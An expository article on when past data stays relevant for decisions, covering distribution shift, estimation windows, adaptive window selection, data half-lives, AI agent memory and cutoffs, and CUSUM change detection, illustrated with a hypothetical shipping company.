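# How far back the past stays relevant for tactical, strategic and policy decisions by learning systems

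## What does it mean for past data to still apply?

A learning system uses records of the past to choose what to do next. It may be a pricing program, a statistical model, an AI agent or an organisation with a good archive. The records describe conditions at the time they were collected, so using them later assumes that whatever matters for the decision has stayed much the same. Statisticians, economists and forecasters have each studied how that assumption fails. In practice, the problem is deciding how far back to look, because old records may describe conditions that no longer hold, and recent ones are often too few to learn much from.

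### One company, three levels of decision

A hypothetical container shipping company with thirty years of records makes decisions at three levels. Tactical decisions are about how to carry out a single action, such as setting each morning's prices for space on its ships. Strategic decisions are about how to combine actions towards a goal, such as choosing every year or so which routes to serve and which ships to buy. Policy decisions set goals and standing rules, such as the board's limits on how much the company may borrow and how large a loss it will risk on any one route. A price lasts a day, and the company soon sees whether customers accept it. A ship may sail for twenty years or more, and a debt rule is seriously tested only in a slump, of which the records may include four or five. Whether the slower decisions also rest on more stable facts is a separate and disputed question.

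Real shipping companies divide the levels differently. *Holistic tactical-level planning in liner shipping* (2020) lists strategic, tactical and operational decisions. Its tactical level covers fleet deployment, sailing speeds and schedules, which companies settle every three to six months. Under that scheme, the invented company's daily pricing would be operational, and the board's debt rule would not have its own level.

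"Policy" has a confusing second meaning in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. There, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions. If the pricing program has learned to quote $1,900 when a ship is half full a week before sailing and $2,600 when it is nearly full, those responses are part of its policy in the technical sense, even though they are tactical decisions. The board's debt rule is policy in the ordinary sense.

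### Distribution shift and its three forms

Distribution shift is a change between the conditions that produced the data a system learned from and the conditions in which it acts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, writes it as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$: the probabilities in training differ from those in use. To see what can differ, let $X$ stand for the inputs, the things a system can observe before it decides, and $Y$ for the outcome it wants to predict. The probability of each combination splits in two ways:

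$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Here $P(Y\mid X)$ is the probability of the outcome given the input. Each standard form of shift changes one factor and holds the other fixed, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out for software that tracks what students know. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits the common names for these shifts to a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, which collected the various terms in one list.

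In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but their relationship to the outcome doesn't. Suppose the company uses a customer's size to predict whether booked cargo will arrive at the dock. Small exporters grow from a tenth of its bookings to half, while the no-show rate for each size of customer stays the same. The company's overall no-show rate still changes, and its estimate for small exporters, which is based on few past cases, now applies to half its bookings.

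Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs. Say a vibration alarm sounds on 90 per cent of voyages with an engine fault and on 5 per cent of voyages without one. When faults occur on 1 voyage in 100, an alarm means a fault about 15 per cent of the time. If the fleet ages and faults rise to 5 in 100, an alarm means a fault about 49 per cent of the time, even though the alarm responds to faulty and sound engines just as it did before. An engineer who still works from the old 15 per cent will inspect too few engines.

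Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the link between inputs and outcomes. For example, a rival opens a faster service, and the quote that used to win a given customer in a given month no longer does. According to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, this is perhaps the hardest form of shift to adapt to, because that link is what a predictive model tries to estimate. Many writers call it "concept drift" even when the change is sudden.

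Real cases often don't fit these forms neatly. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, because a lender's old rule for turning income into a credit rating slowly fails as incomes grow. But if a given salary now buys less, the link between salary and repayment has probably changed too. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are both too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a combined form that arises when one follows the other.

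It is even harder to tell which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Suppose the alarm, which sounds on 5.9 per cent of voyages when the fault rate is 1 in 100, starts to sound on 9.3 per cent, and nobody has yet opened the engines. If faults have become more common and the alarm responds to them as before, the fault rate is now 5 per cent. But perhaps the ships have moved to harsher routes, which cause both more vibration and more faults, and the chance of a fault when the alarm sounds is the same as before. Then the fault rate is only about 1.5 per cent. Both explanations fit the alarm log equally well. To choose between them, the company has to inspect some engines or know something about its routes that is not in the log.

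### How conditions change over time

Distribution shift is a difference between two sets of conditions. Nonstationarity is a change over time in the probabilities that govern a single process. Distribution shift can occur without nonstationarity. For example, a company that learns its prices on Pacific routes and applies them in the Atlantic faces distribution shift even if neither market ever changes.

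A regime is a period in which the governing probabilities stay roughly constant, and a change point, which economists call a structural break, is the moment one regime gives way to another. If a canal closes and freight rates double within a week, the closure is a change point. Drift is gradual change with no specific date, such as the slow growth in the size of ships on a route. Regular cycles are easy to mistake for either. *Holistic tactical-level planning in liner shipping* cites earlier work in which container demand fluctuates with the season every three to six months, so a system with data only from spring may take an ordinary autumn for a new regime.

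The window is the stretch of past data that a learner uses for an estimate. Suppose the pricing desk averages ten years of rates. Many of those rates come from markets that no longer exist, so the average will differ from today's rate. This error is called bias, and adding more old bookings won't remove it. If the desk uses only the past four days, the data fit the present market, but one large customer can shift the average a lot. This error from having too few data is called variance. A longer window usually reduces variance but increases bias, and the best length depends on how fast conditions change and how noisy the data are.

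### Relevance belongs to a question

How long a record stays relevant depends on the question it is used to answer. A ten-year-old page from the company's voyage log, listing the price per container, the ship's speed, the fuel it burned and the storms it met, may be out of date for some questions and still useful for others.

The price is close to useless for tomorrow's quote. According to *ports and container shipping*, an online text on port economics, freight rates depend on available cargo, imbalances between the two directions of trade, competition among shipping lines and the largest ship a route can take. All of these can change in ten years. The fuel entry is still much more useful. *Holistic tactical-level planning in liner shipping* reports that fuel use rises roughly with the cube of speed, so sailing 20 per cent faster burns about 73 per cent more fuel an hour, or 44 per cent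 more over the same distance. That relation comes from the water and the hull, so for a ship still in service the old entry remains good evidence of how much fuel a given speed needs, though not of what the fuel costs. The storm entry may also be sound, provided the storm climate on that route has changed little, which someone should check. Severe storms are rare, so discarding the old records would leave the company with hardly any.

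A theory of when findings carry over gives this a more exact form. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked when the result of an experiment in one population holds in another. Their first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, one can take the age-specific effects from Los Angeles and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

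$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The expression $do(x)$ means that the experimenter sets the treatment $x$, $z$ is age, $y$ is the outcome, and the star marks New York.

The same reasoning applies when Los Angeles and New York are replaced by ten years ago and today. Ten years ago, the company tested a discount that raised bookings by 10 per cent among small customers and 2 per cent among large ones. Each group then made half of the bookings, so the average gain was 6 per cent. Today small customers make a fifth of the bookings. If each group still responds as it did, the discount should now raise bookings by 3.6 per cent, so the company can still use the trial's results for each group even though the old average is wrong for today.

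The correction can also make the estimate worse. In a second example from Pearl and Bareinboim, the trial recorded language skill, which is correlated with age but has no effect on the outcome. Suppose that the company's old files similarly record only whether a customer booked by telephone or online, that small customers used to prefer the telephone, and that telephone bookings have since collapsed. If customers of every size moved online, the size mix is unchanged and the old 6 per cent still applies without adjustment. If booking habits stayed the same and the small customers left, the figure needs correcting. The recorded numbers fit both explanations. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal question, which statistics alone cannot settle.

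Pearl and Bareinboim's method is to draw the causes and effects as a diagram and mark each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, nothing carries over from one setting to the other. They admit that this requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram does, and people at a company looking back ten years may not remember enough to do it. Still, the method replaces a vague worry about the data's age with a list of specific things that might have changed.

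### Why old data lose value

A change in the world is only one reason old records lose value. The surviving records may also be incomplete. If the company kept its accepted bookings but deleted the quotes that customers refused, nobody can work out how customers responded to price, even if the market has not changed. Changes in measurement can also make old records less useful. *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2020) describes how statistical offices keep their surveys unchanged for as long as they can, because a redesign may make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones, but must still redesign them from time to time. The resulting jump in a series can look just like a change point.

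Past data can also apply less well when the question changes. Suppose a company used to ask which price would fill this week's ship and now asks which price will keep a customer for five years. Its old booking records are still accurate, and the market may be the same, but the records are only partly relevant to the new question.

The company needs to know which of these has happened because the remedies conflict. If the world has changed, it should drop, discount or reweight the old data. If the record is thin, dropping data makes it thinner, so the company needs to look for other sources and accept a wider margin of error. If the question has changed, it should search the archive for entries it didn't need before, such as the dates on which customers left.

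### Where an AI agent keeps its past

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with software tools. If the company used one to set prices or plan routes, the agent would draw on past data from three places: the model's trained weights, the agent's context and stored memory, and the records it looks up. Surveys classify these sources slightly differently. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) separates the weights, the context window and external storage, while *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth category for the agent's log of its own earlier steps and events. Data in each place ages differently, so it matters to the company which one an answer came from.

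A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it learned from data up to a cutoff date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as both the "reliable knowledge cutoff" and the "training data cutoff" of a model released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic promises there not to retire the model before September 2027, so a company could still be running it fourteen months after its training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026.

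A model's knowledge cutoff is less sharp than the stated date suggests. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used a change-point algorithm to find where their answers got worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came at September 2023, although its declared cutoff was July 2024 and the model gave September 2021 when asked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a partial drop in February 2023 and a steep one in December 2024, close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. These models are now well behind the frontier, but the finding agrees with earlier work. *Dated Data* (2024) showed that the effective cutoff varies by source, so if a model's advertised cutoff is 2023, its knowledge of the tax code might still stop at 2022. A model's knowledge can also extend a few months past the stated date,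 as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out.

Context is the text a model can see while it works, and stored memory consists of notes that an agent saves and rereads in later sessions. Context windows have grown very large, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens (word fragments) for each of its four current models. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a larger window does not replace stored memory, because it keeps nothing from one session to the next and offers no way to pick out what matters from months of history. Stored notes, however, can go out of date. For example, an agent might note in March that a port charges $180 to handle a container, and the port might raise the fee in June. The note is then a stale memory, which means it was true when the agent recorded it but no longer is.

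Looked-up records are documents, databases and web pages that the agent searches when it needs them. They can be the most current of the three, but only if somebody keeps them up to date and the search finds the latest version. Once the agent finds a document, the text enters its context, so the two categories overlap. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing where an answer comes from by switching off search and saved notes. If the model still answers reliably, the answer comes from its weights. An answer that depends on documents the agent can cite comes from external records.

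The agent may now hold three different handling fees for the same port. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) finds the surveys agreed that retrieval is fairly well understood, and that the least-solved problems are resolving conflicts, reasoning about time, forgetting selectively and updating what is stored. Access to search doesn't help if the agent doesn't recognize that it should search. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, indirectly whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. It answered from outdated American standards without expressing doubt, although the European Union had made that level its legal limit in February 2024, some months after the model's measured cutoff.

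## How much old data should a learner keep?

For two simple kinds of change, a sudden break and a steady drift, basic algebra gives the amount of history that best balances bias and variance. But the calculation requires the size of the break or the speed of the drift, which learners seldom know. Much of the research on windows therefore studies how to choose well without this information.

### After a sudden break

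Suppose the shipping company wants to estimate the current freight rate on a route whose market changed two months ago. It has $n = 2$ monthly figures from after the change and $N = 20$ from before. Each figure is the market's true average at the time plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the change moved the true average by $d$.

If the company averages only the new figures, its expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n$. If it pools all the figures, the noise falls to $\sigma^2/(n+N)$, but a share $N/(n+N)$ of them are off by $d$. The expected squared error is then

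$$\left(\frac{N}{n+N}\right)^2 d^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n+N}$$

The formula for a break in the average in Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, has the same two terms. Pooling beats using the new data alone when this sum is below $\sigma^2/n$, which simplifies to

$$d^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the right-hand side is 0.55, so pooling reduces the squared error if the break $d$ is smaller than about 0.74. Using only the new figures gives a squared error of 0.50 regardless of the size of the break. Pooling gives 0.25 if $d = 0.5$ and 0.87 if $d = 1$.

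The company doesn't have to choose between these extremes. It can give the old average a weight $a$ and the new average a weight $1-a$. The squared error is then $a^2(d^2+\sigma^2/N)+(1-a)^2\sigma^2/n$, which is smallest when

$$a = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\sigma^2/n+\sigma^2/N+d^2}$$

For $d = 0.5$, the old figures get 63 per cent of the weight and the error falls to 0.19. For $d = 1$, they get 32 per cent and the error is 0.34. As the break grows, the weight shrinks towards zero and the error rises towards 0.50 but never passes it, so correctly weighted old data never hurt in this setting.

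The company doesn't know $d$. It can estimate $d$ by the difference between the new and old averages, but the variance of that estimate is $\sigma^2(1/n+1/N)$, which equals the break-even value of $d^2$. A break at the break-even point is therefore only one standard error from zero, and the company can hardly tell it from no break. The table gives the expected squared errors, including the error when the company puts its estimate of $d$ into the weighting formula. The last row assumes normally distributed noise with a known variance.

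| Size of the break ($d$) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All data pooled | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 3.35 |
| Best weighting, $d$ known | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Same formula, $d$ estimated | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

When $d$ is estimated, most of the benefit is gone by $d = 1$. At $d = 2$ the company would do better to discard the old figures, because a large break sometimes looks small in two months of data, so the old figures get too much weight.

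Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, studied the same choice for regression models, which forecast one quantity from others. They proved that including data from before a break can produce better forecasts than the standard solution of using only data from after it. Under their assumptions, the best window contains a larger share of old data when the break is small, when few observations have come in since, and when the noise increased at the break. Old observations are more precise than new ones if the noise increased.

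They also simulated 5,000 series for each of several kinds of break. One method estimated the break and then worked out how much old data to include. It had the problem in the table's last row, and generally did slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated break. In one case, the series had 100 observations with a break after the 75th, where the carry-over from one value to the next fell from 0.9 to 0.7. Dropping the old data cut the squared error to 65 per cent of that from a full-series forecast, and the more elaborate method cut it to 69 per cent.

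Dropping old data was not always the best choice, though. When a predictor's effect changed only slightly, a plain average of forecasts from many windows cut the error to 79 per cent of the error from using all the data, while using only the data after the estimated break cut it to 86 per cent. When only the noise changed, with its standard deviation rising fourfold, dropping old data made the error 21 per cent larger than using everything. Even when using only the data after the estimated break worked well, this was partly an accident. In some runs with a large break after observation 75, the test for change points put the break at observation 62 on average, so the "post-break" window still included about a dozen useful old observations.

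### What old data are worth

The same arithmetic gives old data an exchange rate. The average of $N$ old figures has a squared error of $d^2+\sigma^2/N$ as an estimate of today's average, so those figures are worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eq}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{d^2+\sigma^2/N}$$

new ones. With $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, the company's 20 old figures are worth 3.3 new ones. Added to the two it has, that makes 5.3, and $1/5.3$ is the 0.19 in the table. Another 20 old figures would add only 0.3 of a new one, and an endless supply would be worth no more than four.

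A similar limit holds for models that learn a whole probability distribution rather than just an average. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Time and the Value of Data* for models fitted by maximum likelihood, a standard method. With unlimited data from the old conditions, such a model learns those conditions perfectly, but it is still wrong about current conditions by the gap between the old and current distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A finite amount of current data leaves an error of the same size, so unlimited old data is worth no more than that finite amount.

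A fixed discount for age therefore can't be right. If five-year-old data always kept 60 per cent of their value, an endless supply of them would be worth as much as an endless supply of new data. The discount has to grow with both the age and the amount of old data. Valavi and colleagues also conclude that a company's archive protects it less from competitors than managers tend to think, since a newcomer with enough recent data can build a more accurate model. They add that deleting old data can improve accuracy. This is consistent with the result about correct weights, because their models count every training example equally, as pooling does.

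One study measured how fast text ages by training a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next word in posts from the discussion site Reddit. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text were as useful as 50 megabytes of current text.

The rate at which data loses predictive value depends heavily on the subject. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) found this in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* when they repeated the measurement for separate Reddit forums. For each forum, they fitted a half-life, the time a dataset takes to lose half its predictive value.

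| Reddit forum | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| History | over 100 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Movies | 27 |
| Technology | 13 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

The longest of these are extrapolations, because Reddit has existed only since 2005. All of them apply to datasets of 100 megabytes and, by the argument above, would be shorter for larger ones. A smooth half-life can also hide sudden or seasonal changes in value. Posts about politics from October 2012 lost most of their value around 2015, as the American presidential campaign began, and hockey posts gained and lost value with the season.

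Valavi and colleagues suggest that how quickly data age depends partly on the number of new events. The half-life was 6.9 years for American football, where each team then played 16 games a season, and 3.7 years for basketball, where each played 82. Baseball teams play 162 games, but the half-life was 5.7 years, which they attribute to longer playing careers.

### When conditions drift

Suppose the true average moves by $\delta$ a year in one direction, the company records $r$ events a year, and it averages the past $w$ years. The records in the window are $w/2$ years old on average, so the estimate lags the truth by $\delta w/2$. The window holds $rw$ events. The expected squared error is therefore

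$$\frac{\delta^2w^2}{4}+\frac{\sigma^2}{rw}$$

Lengthening the window raises the first term and lowers the second. The best length is where the two effects cancel, $\delta^2w/2=\sigma^2/(rw^2)$, which gives

$$w=\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{r\delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Suppose the market price of a container slot rises by $100 a year, individual bookings vary around it with a standard deviation of $200, and the company makes 100 bookings a year on the route. The best window is then 0.43 years, or about five months, and the typical error is $37. The typical error would rise to $101 with a two-year window, almost entirely because of lag, and to $69 with a one-month window, almost entirely because of noise.

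Because of the cube root, the window changes slowly with the quantities that determine it. With eight times as many bookings a year, the window would be half as long but would hold four times as many bookings. Mistakes about the drift also add fairly little to the squared error. A company that assumes half the true drift chooses a window 59 per cent too long, which raises its squared error 26 per cent above the minimum. If it assumes twice the true drift, its squared error is 19 per cent above the minimum.

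If the drift is steady, the company can remove the lag by fitting a straight line through the window and using its value at the most recent record. But this estimate has about four times the noise variance of a plain average over the same records, and it will overshoot when the market changes direction.

### Letting the data choose the window

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, devised a procedure that needs neither the date of a break nor the speed of a drift. The records arrive in periods, such as days, and the aim is to estimate today's average. For a window covering the last $k$ periods, they show that the error is very probably no larger than $\phi_k+\psi_k$. Here $\phi_k$ is the largest difference between today's true average and that of any period in the window, and $\psi_k$ is a margin for noise. Both are unknown, so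 the procedure estimates them:

1. For each window length $k$, calculate the average $\hat\mu_k$ of the $n_k$ records in the window and their standard deviation $\hat v_k$.
2. Calculate a noise margin from that spread:
$$\hat\psi_k=\hat v_k\sqrt{\frac{2L}{n_k}}+\frac{8ML}{3(n_k-1)}$$
Here $M$ is the width of the range in which the values can fall, and $L=\log(2/p)$, where $p$ is a small tolerated probability of error. If the window holds a single record, the margin is simply $M$.
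3. Estimate the bias by comparing the window with every shorter window $i$:
$$\hat\phi_k=\max_{i\le k}\Big(|\hat\mu_k-\hat\mu_i|-\hat\psi_k-\hat\psi_i\Big)_+$$
The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.
4. Choose the window with the smallest $\hat\phi_k+\hat\psi_k$ and use its average.

The comparison in step 3 works because a short window, though noisy, is nearly up to date. If nothing has changed, the long and short averages should agree within their noise margins. A larger gap must come from the older records.

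In an example with two windows, the last ten days give an average price of $2,000 with a margin of $60, and the last hundred days give $1,850 with a margin of $20. The gap is $150, of which noise could explain $80, so the estimated bias of the long window is $70. Adding its $20 margin brings its total to $90, against $60 for the short window, so the procedure selects the short window. If the hundred-day average were $1,950, noise could explain the whole $50 gap. The long window's estimated bias would then be zero and its total $20, so the procedure would select it instead.

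In that second case the market may really have moved by $50. The procedure keeps old data when the evidence is unclear, so it can miss any bias that the noise could hide. Han and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the error is at most a constant and a logarithmic factor times the smallest value of $\phi_k+\psi_k$ for any window. If conditions changed abruptly $K$ periods ago and have been stable since, the estimate is about as good as one made by someone who knew $K$. If the average moves by at most $\Delta$ between consecutive records, a forecaster who knew $\Delta$ would choose a window of order $\Delta^{-2/3}$ and get an error of order $\Delta^{1/3}$. The procedure matches that error, up to the same factor, without knowing $\Delta$.

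These are the same powers as in the drift formula, where $\Delta$ is $\delta/r$. If the drift becomes eight times slower, the best window holds four times as many records and the error halves.

The guarantee is of little use when records are scarce. With one record in each of twenty periods and an allowed overall failure probability of 10 per cent, the second term of the noise margin for the full window is about as wide as the whole range of possible values. Two averages can't differ by more than that range, so comparing them can't reveal any bias. It takes about 250 records to bring that term down to a tenth of the range.

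The records can be a model's past errors instead of prices, and the procedure then estimates how accurate the model is now. Applying it to the difference between two models' errors indicates which one to use. Han and colleagues choose among many models by running these comparisons as a knockout tournament.

### Averaging over windows and discounting by age

A forecaster can also make a forecast from each of many windows and take the plain average, as Pesaran and Pick did, instead of choosing one window. The newest record is in every window and the oldest is only in the longest, so older records get less weight. With 100 records and windows of every length from 10 to 100, the newest record gets 2.6 per cent of the total weight and the oldest about 0.01 per cent.

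Exponential discounting gives each record a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the weight of the next newer one. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the weight halves every 13 or 14 records, and even an endless archive gives an estimate no steadier than a plain average of 39 records. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight halves every 69 records, and the estimate can be no steadier than a plain average of 199.

Pesaran and Pick calculated exact forecast errors for a series of 100 observations. Without a break, averaging forecasts across estimation windows added about 0.01 of the noise variance to the error, compared with using all the data equally. When the mean of the series had shifted by one standard deviation of the noise ten observations before the forecast, averaging reduced the error by about 0.3 of the noise variance. Discounting old data at 0.95 did better than averaging in that case, and discounting at 0.99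 did worse. For small breaks, 0.99 did better than averaging and 0.95 did worse. A good discount rate therefore depends on the size and date of the break, which a forecaster rarely knows. In simulations, averaging also beat using only the data after an estimated break for shifts of up to three quarters of a standard deviation, but did worse for a shift of a full standard deviation.

On real data the differences were small. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices, with data up to November 2008. Averaging over windows had 0.968 of the error of using only data after the last detected break. An expanding window, which keeps all the data, had 0.970, and averaging was not significantly better than this in any of the 20 series. Weekly returns are so noisy compared with changes in their average that the break-even rule favours long windows.

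### How adaptive windows perform

Two papers from 2026 apply data-driven windows to harder forecasting problems. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) considers forecasts that condense a hundred or more economic series into a few common factors. Nobody observes the factors directly, so the window affects the estimates of both the factors and their effect.

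Djogbenou's method fits a trend to the relationships within a longer pilot window to estimate them at the end of the sample. It then selects the shorter window whose forecast is closest to the pilot window's forecast. In simulations with 100 series and 100 to 500 periods, the typical error was 0.44 to 0.58 times the error from using the full sample when the relationships changed, and 1.00 to 1.04 times when they were stable. An earlier method that treats the factors as known had an error of 0.48 to 0.69 times the full-sample error when the relationships changed.

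The method thus made forecasts slightly worse in stable times and much better in unstable ones, but the simulated changes were very large. In the sudden version, the baseline of the forecast series jumped by four standard deviations of its noise, and the effect of the factor tripled. Changes that large make it obvious that old data mislead, even without a subtle rule. The paper also doesn't test the method on real data.

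Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, did use real data, to forecast two measures of financial risk. Value-at-risk is a loss that should be exceeded on only a small share of days, and expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. Their method selects the longest window that is not detectably worse than any shorter one. For each shorter window, it measures how much less accurate the long window's estimate is on the recent data. To set the permitted drop in accuracy, they resample the shorter window many times to see how much estimates vary by chance, and use the 90th percentile of that variation. This doesn't make the whole procedure 90 per cent reliable, since it involves many overlapping comparisons.

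In simulations of 2,000 days in which the average loss suddenly doubled halfway through, the adaptive window had a cumulative excess error of 5.0, compared with 7.8 for a fixed 250-day window and 35.4 for the full history. When the average instead wandered slowly at random, the 250-day window did slightly better than the adaptive one, with an error of 4.9 compared with 5.4.

Li and colleagues then forecast the daily risk of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the end of 2006 to October 2025. They scored the forecasts with a loss function that is lower for more accurate forecasts of both measures. The competing methods included an earlier adaptive method that set its threshold with a fixed formula.

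| Window | 2006–2025 | 2008 crisis | Covid-19 | 2025 tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, resampled threshold | 2.26 | 3.25 | 4.05 | 2.31 |
| Adaptive, earlier method | 2.31 | 3.19 | 3.88 | 2.39 |
| Fixed, 250 days | 2.36 | 3.66 | 4.18 | 2.39 |
| Fixed, 750 days | 2.42 | 4.04 | 4.22 | 2.30 |
| Full history | 2.44 | 4.18 | 4.14 | 2.33 |

Over the whole period, the new method's loss was 4 per cent lower than the 250-day window's and 7 per cent lower than the full history's. Its advantage over the fixed windows was largest during the 2008 crisis. During the turmoil over American tariffs in 2025, the 750-day window performed best, by a small margin.

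### When the window holds no crisis

All these rules are designed to minimize average error, and most days are ordinary, so they can favor a window that suits ordinary days but contains no crisis. At the end of June 2007, a 250-day window of stock prices reached back about a year, while the last deep fall in American shares had ended in 2002. Estimates from such a window described a calm market accurately but contained no information about crashes. An adaptive window doesn't solve this, because it shortens only after large losses have begun. That helps with the following weeks but is too late for anyone who borrowed money relying on the calm estimate.

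The S&P 500 test doesn't show whether a longer memory that included earlier crashes would have helped in 2008. Its data begin in January 2005, so in the summer of 2007 even the "full history" covered only two and a half years of mostly quiet trading. The full history's poor score in that crisis is therefore evidence against relying on a long calm record.

For the shipping company, this matters most for the board's limit on borrowing. If its thirty years of records contain four slumps, and slumps begin at random at that rate, the chance that no slump begins is 77 per cent in a two-year window and 26 per cent in a ten-year window. The five-month window that is best for quoting prices would nearly always leave the board with no slump to study. The company can use recent bookings to estimate the going price and the full archive to estimate how bad a slump can get.

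According to Li and colleagues, bank regulators require at least 250 observations and, for forecasts of expected shortfall, a further 12-month period of stress. But someone still has to judge whether an old crisis resembles the next one.

In February 2022, the Bank of England forecast inflation of 5.5 per cent for early 2023, but the actual figure was 10.2 per cent. At a parliamentary hearing in May 2023, the committee's chair asked why the Bank, which is more than 300 years old, looked at only the last 30 years when it considered the risks to inflation. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, answered that monetary policy had worked differently before the Bank began to target inflation (Pesaran and Smith, 2024, *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*).

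That is a sound reason to distrust the older data on how inflation responds to interest rates. But the 30 years before 2020 were also unusually free of large shocks to the real economy, as Pesaran and Smith note, so data from the current policy regime held little evidence about the effects of such a shock. Other central banks made similar errors. The longer record included the high inflation of the 1970s, but to use it the Bank would have had to separate the effects of the oil shocks from those of a monetary regime that no longer existed.

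## How can a learner tell that conditions have changed?

The window rules described so far adapt to change without signaling that one has occurred. That is enough for a pricing program, which only needs a good average. A company deciding whether to cancel a long contract also wants to know whether the market has changed, and roughly when. Some change detectors process observations as they arrive and are designed to raise an alarm soon after a change. Others search a finished record for the dates of past changes.

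### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, accumulates deviations that are too small to mean much separately. Suppose a route's weekly freight rate has averaged $2,000 with a standard deviation of $100, and the company wants to catch a rise of $100. Each week it takes the excess over $2,000, subtracts an allowance of $50, and adds the result to a running sum that can't fall below zero:

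$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+x_t-2000-50)$$

It raises an alarm when the sum passes $500.

| Week | Rate ($) | Excess minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,030 | −20 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,920 | −130 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,060 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 2,140 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 2,070 | 20 | 120 |
| 6 | 2,190 | 140 | 260 |
| 7 | 2,120 | 70 | 330 |
| 8 | 2,040 | −10 | 320 |
| 9 | 2,210 | 160 | 480 |
| 10 | 2,130 | 80 | 560 |

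The alarm comes in week 10, although no single rate was three or more standard deviations from the old average. The sum was last zero in week 2, so the rise probably began soon afterwards. A mirror-image sum detects falls.

The allowance is half the rise that the company wants to catch, which is the usual choice according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook. The reason lies in a more general version of the test. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe a sum of log-likelihood ratios, where each ratio compares how probable an observation is after the change with how probable it was before. For normally distributed rates and a rise of $\delta$, the log of that ratio is

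$$\ell(x)=\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\left(x-\mu_0-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the old average. Apart from the factor in front, this is the excess minus half the rise. If the learner knows the probabilities before and after the change, no procedure with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay, as *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) notes. In practice the learner has to guess the size of the change. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university slides, adds that a small allowance suits small shifts but reacts slowly to large ones.

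### False alarms against delay

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. This trade-off is usually measured by the average number of observations before a false alarm and the average delay in detecting a real change. The table gives both for a two-sided CUSUM with an allowance of half a standard deviation. The figures for a threshold of 5 standard deviations come from a software maker's guide, JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, and the others come from a standard approximation.

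| Threshold (standard deviations) | Observations per false alarm | Delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay for a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 169 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 465 | 10 | 38 |
| 6 | 1,290 | 12 | 51 |

Each step up in the threshold makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds only two observations to the delay for the larger shift. This agrees with a result that Xie and colleagues give for very low false-alarm rates. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old conditions, the delay of the best detector is about

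$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

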